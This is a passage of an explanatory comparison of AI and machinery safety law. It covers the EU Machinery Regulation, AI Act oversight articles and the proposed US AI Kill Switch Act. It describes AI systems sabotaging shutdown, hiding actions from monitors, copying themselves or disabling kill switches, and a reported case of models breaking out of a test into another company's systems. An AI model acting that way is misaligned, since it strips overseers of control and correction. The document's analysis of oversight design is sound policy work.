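The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Annex III lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before its manufacturer can sell it. Under section 1.2.1, the manufacturer establishes the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Even while the machine is learning, neither it nor its operators may then modify the settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation.

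For example, a robot arm that learns to stack boxes might have to slow to a quarter of a metre per second when a person comes near. The arm may learn a quicker route or a better grip, but it must not learn to ignore the speed limit to stack more boxes, and a shift supervisor must not raise the limit to meet a deadline. The arm could still make the limit stricter, since the ban covers only changes that could be hazardous.

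Annex III adds three requirements for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy:

- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe.

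The first of these addresses the problem that a learning machine can make a fixed limit inadequate without changing it. If the arm begins to approach from an angle that its person detector covers badly, the same speed limit protects people less, much as retraining the driving network reduced the coverage of an unchanged monitor. A defined movement space rules out some of these changes, though the arm could still learn unsafe movements within it.

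Most manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but an outside body must take part in assessing the products listed in Part A of Annex I. These include safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function. They also include machines with such a system built in, if the system was not already on the market as a separate product. For these machines, the outside assessment covers only the built-in system.

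Using a neural network to plan the robot arm's movements does not bring it under these entries if a conventional scanner detects people, but using a learned vision system to detect them may. This gives the manufacturer a practical reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function, as the industrial safety standards also do. The Regulation requires that faults and errors in the control system do not lead to hazardous situations, but it lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve this and does not prescribe separate hardware.

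### Oversight and backup in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has broader requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. As adopted, it classed AI safety components of machinery that need outside assessment as high-risk. An omnibus law amended the Act in 2026, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for its dates and how it now relates to the Machinery Regulation.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it is behaving strangely, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much, which was part of the problem with the safety driver in Tempe.

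Article 15 requires systems to be resilient to errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to alter how they work. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

Neither article specifies how independent these safeguards must be. A stop button could work by sending a request to the software it is supposed to stop. The text permits backups as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require them to have different sensors, training data or developers from the main system. Article 14 has a similar gap for human overseers, who may see only what the AI reports about itself. Some flexibility is unavoidable because the law covers both medical devices and software for sorting job applications, which have very different safe states. But unless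 technical standards or regulators demand more, a developer could meet the law's wording with safeguards that fail together with the AI.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

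In the text that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to shut down or restrict its AI, but the company would operate the controls. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers. Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult two other officials and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or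 $100 million in damage that nobody intended. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might only slow the model down or disable one capability. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered this case, because its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the models were taking part in a security test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when they reached another company's computers, but the text does not settle this. One of the models was also unreleased, so it had no outside customers and presumably no revenue.

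Lieu argues mainly that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, so companies need a working off switch and the government needs clear authority to order its use. Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. A public authority could also act when a company hesitates to switch off a product that earns it billions.

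Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. This is convincing for attacks that take minutes, since officials must first establish what happened and consult one another, but less so for an agent that stays active for days. Thierer also expects companies to do the minimum that the law requires instead of competing on safety. Knight's compliance review shows that this can happen, although Knight had done no better on the same system before the rule existed.

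Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident, but the posted draft has a print date of 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the technical objection that a model may copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. Whether it can disable the switch depends on how the company builds the switch. If engineers can cut a machine's power or network connection from equipment the model cannot reach, the model cannot prevent it. Copies on other people's computers are harder to stop, as are models that developers have published for anyone to download. The voluntary US practices of October 2026 call for monitors to be out of the model's reach, but the bill sets no such requirement for the switch and leaves the details to later rules and voluntary standards.

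Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill in 2026, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and its status as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process.

### How the four texts compare

| | Who may change or use the limit | Separate hardware or software | How the duty scales with risk |
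|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The broker alone, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks | Automated checks before orders leave; software from a company independent of the customer | The broker sets limits for each customer and must be able to justify them |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer sets it; the machine and operators may not make hazardous changes | Not prescribed | The risk assessment sets the limits; listed learned safety systems need outside assessment |
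| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Human overseers must be able to override or stop the system | Not prescribed; backups are optional | Applies to high-risk systems; oversight depends on risk, autonomy and context |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The company operates the switch; the government can order its use | Not prescribed in the bill | Computing cost and revenue decide who is covered; orders must be proportionate |

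The Machinery Regulation has the clearest rule against a component changing its own limits. The SEC's rule is the most specific about where to place the check. In the Knight case, the SEC found that controls had to work immediately before orders reached the market, so that they also covered errors by the last program in the chain. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a gateway between the agent and the outside world, rather than a filter on the instructions it receives.

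The Kill Switch Act's thresholds are easier to apply than a risk assessment, but they measure danger only indirectly. A company with $400 million in revenue could run a model as capable as a larger competitor's and have no duty to maintain a switch. The SEC's rule avoids this problem by covering any broker that can send orders to a market, including small brokers, whose programs can also send 1,000 orders a second.
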